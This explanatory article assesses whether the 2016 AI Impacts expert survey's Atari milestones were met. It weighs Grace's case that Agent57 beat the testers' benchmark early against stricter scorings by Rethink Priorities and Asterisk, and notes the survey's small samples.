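In 2016, before the tournament, AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers. It asked some of them when it would be feasible for AI to beat professional game testers at Atari games as a group. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The median answer was a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026.

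Grace argued in April 2020 that Agent57 had probably met this milestone, six years before the date by which the forecast gave it even odds. The main difficulty is that the milestone says "all" Atari games, and Agent57 played 57 of the hundreds made for the Atari 2600. Grace noted that researchers had picked 50 of the 57 at random from 123 suitable games, with no obvious bias toward easy ones. An agent that could handle this sample could probably handle most of the rest, and a well-funded laboratory would have had a year to close any gap. Grace thought the task had more likely than not become feasible.

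Others marked the milestone as unmet. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* lists it as unmet as of February 2023. It counts only what laboratories had publicly achieved, a stricter test than the survey's, which also covers things a laboratory could do but hasn't tried. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) also marks the milestone as unmet, but describes it as beating "the best human Atari players", which is much harder than beating testers who had practiced for two hours. Even in 2023, LBC beat the human world record in only 24 of the 57 games.

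Grace's argument is stronger under the survey's original wording. Agent57 beat the testers' scores on every game in the standard set, and the survey didn't require results on hundreds of others. Some doubt remains because a few games outside the set might have needed new methods that took more than a year to develop.

Even if Grace is right, the early result is weak evidence that the researchers were too pessimistic, because an event with a 10% chance by 2021 should sometimes happen by then. The samples were also small, with 19 people answering one version of the Atari question and 20 answering the other, because each respondent saw only a few of the survey's questions. The first group estimated how many years it would take to reach given probabilities, and its median for a 90% chance was 15 years. The second group estimated the probability within given numbers of years, and its median for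 20 years was 60%. Both medians gave even odds at ten years, but the different answers about later years suggest that the forecasts were rough.

One Atari milestone in the same survey came later than expected. Researchers gave even odds that by 2021 AI could beat human novices at half of all Atari games after only 20 minutes of training, but Rethink Priorities and Asterisk both marked this as unmet in 2023. The researchers had expected this fast learning five years before mastery of every game, but DeepMind's Agent57 reached the human baseline on all 57 games first, after an enormous amount of practice.
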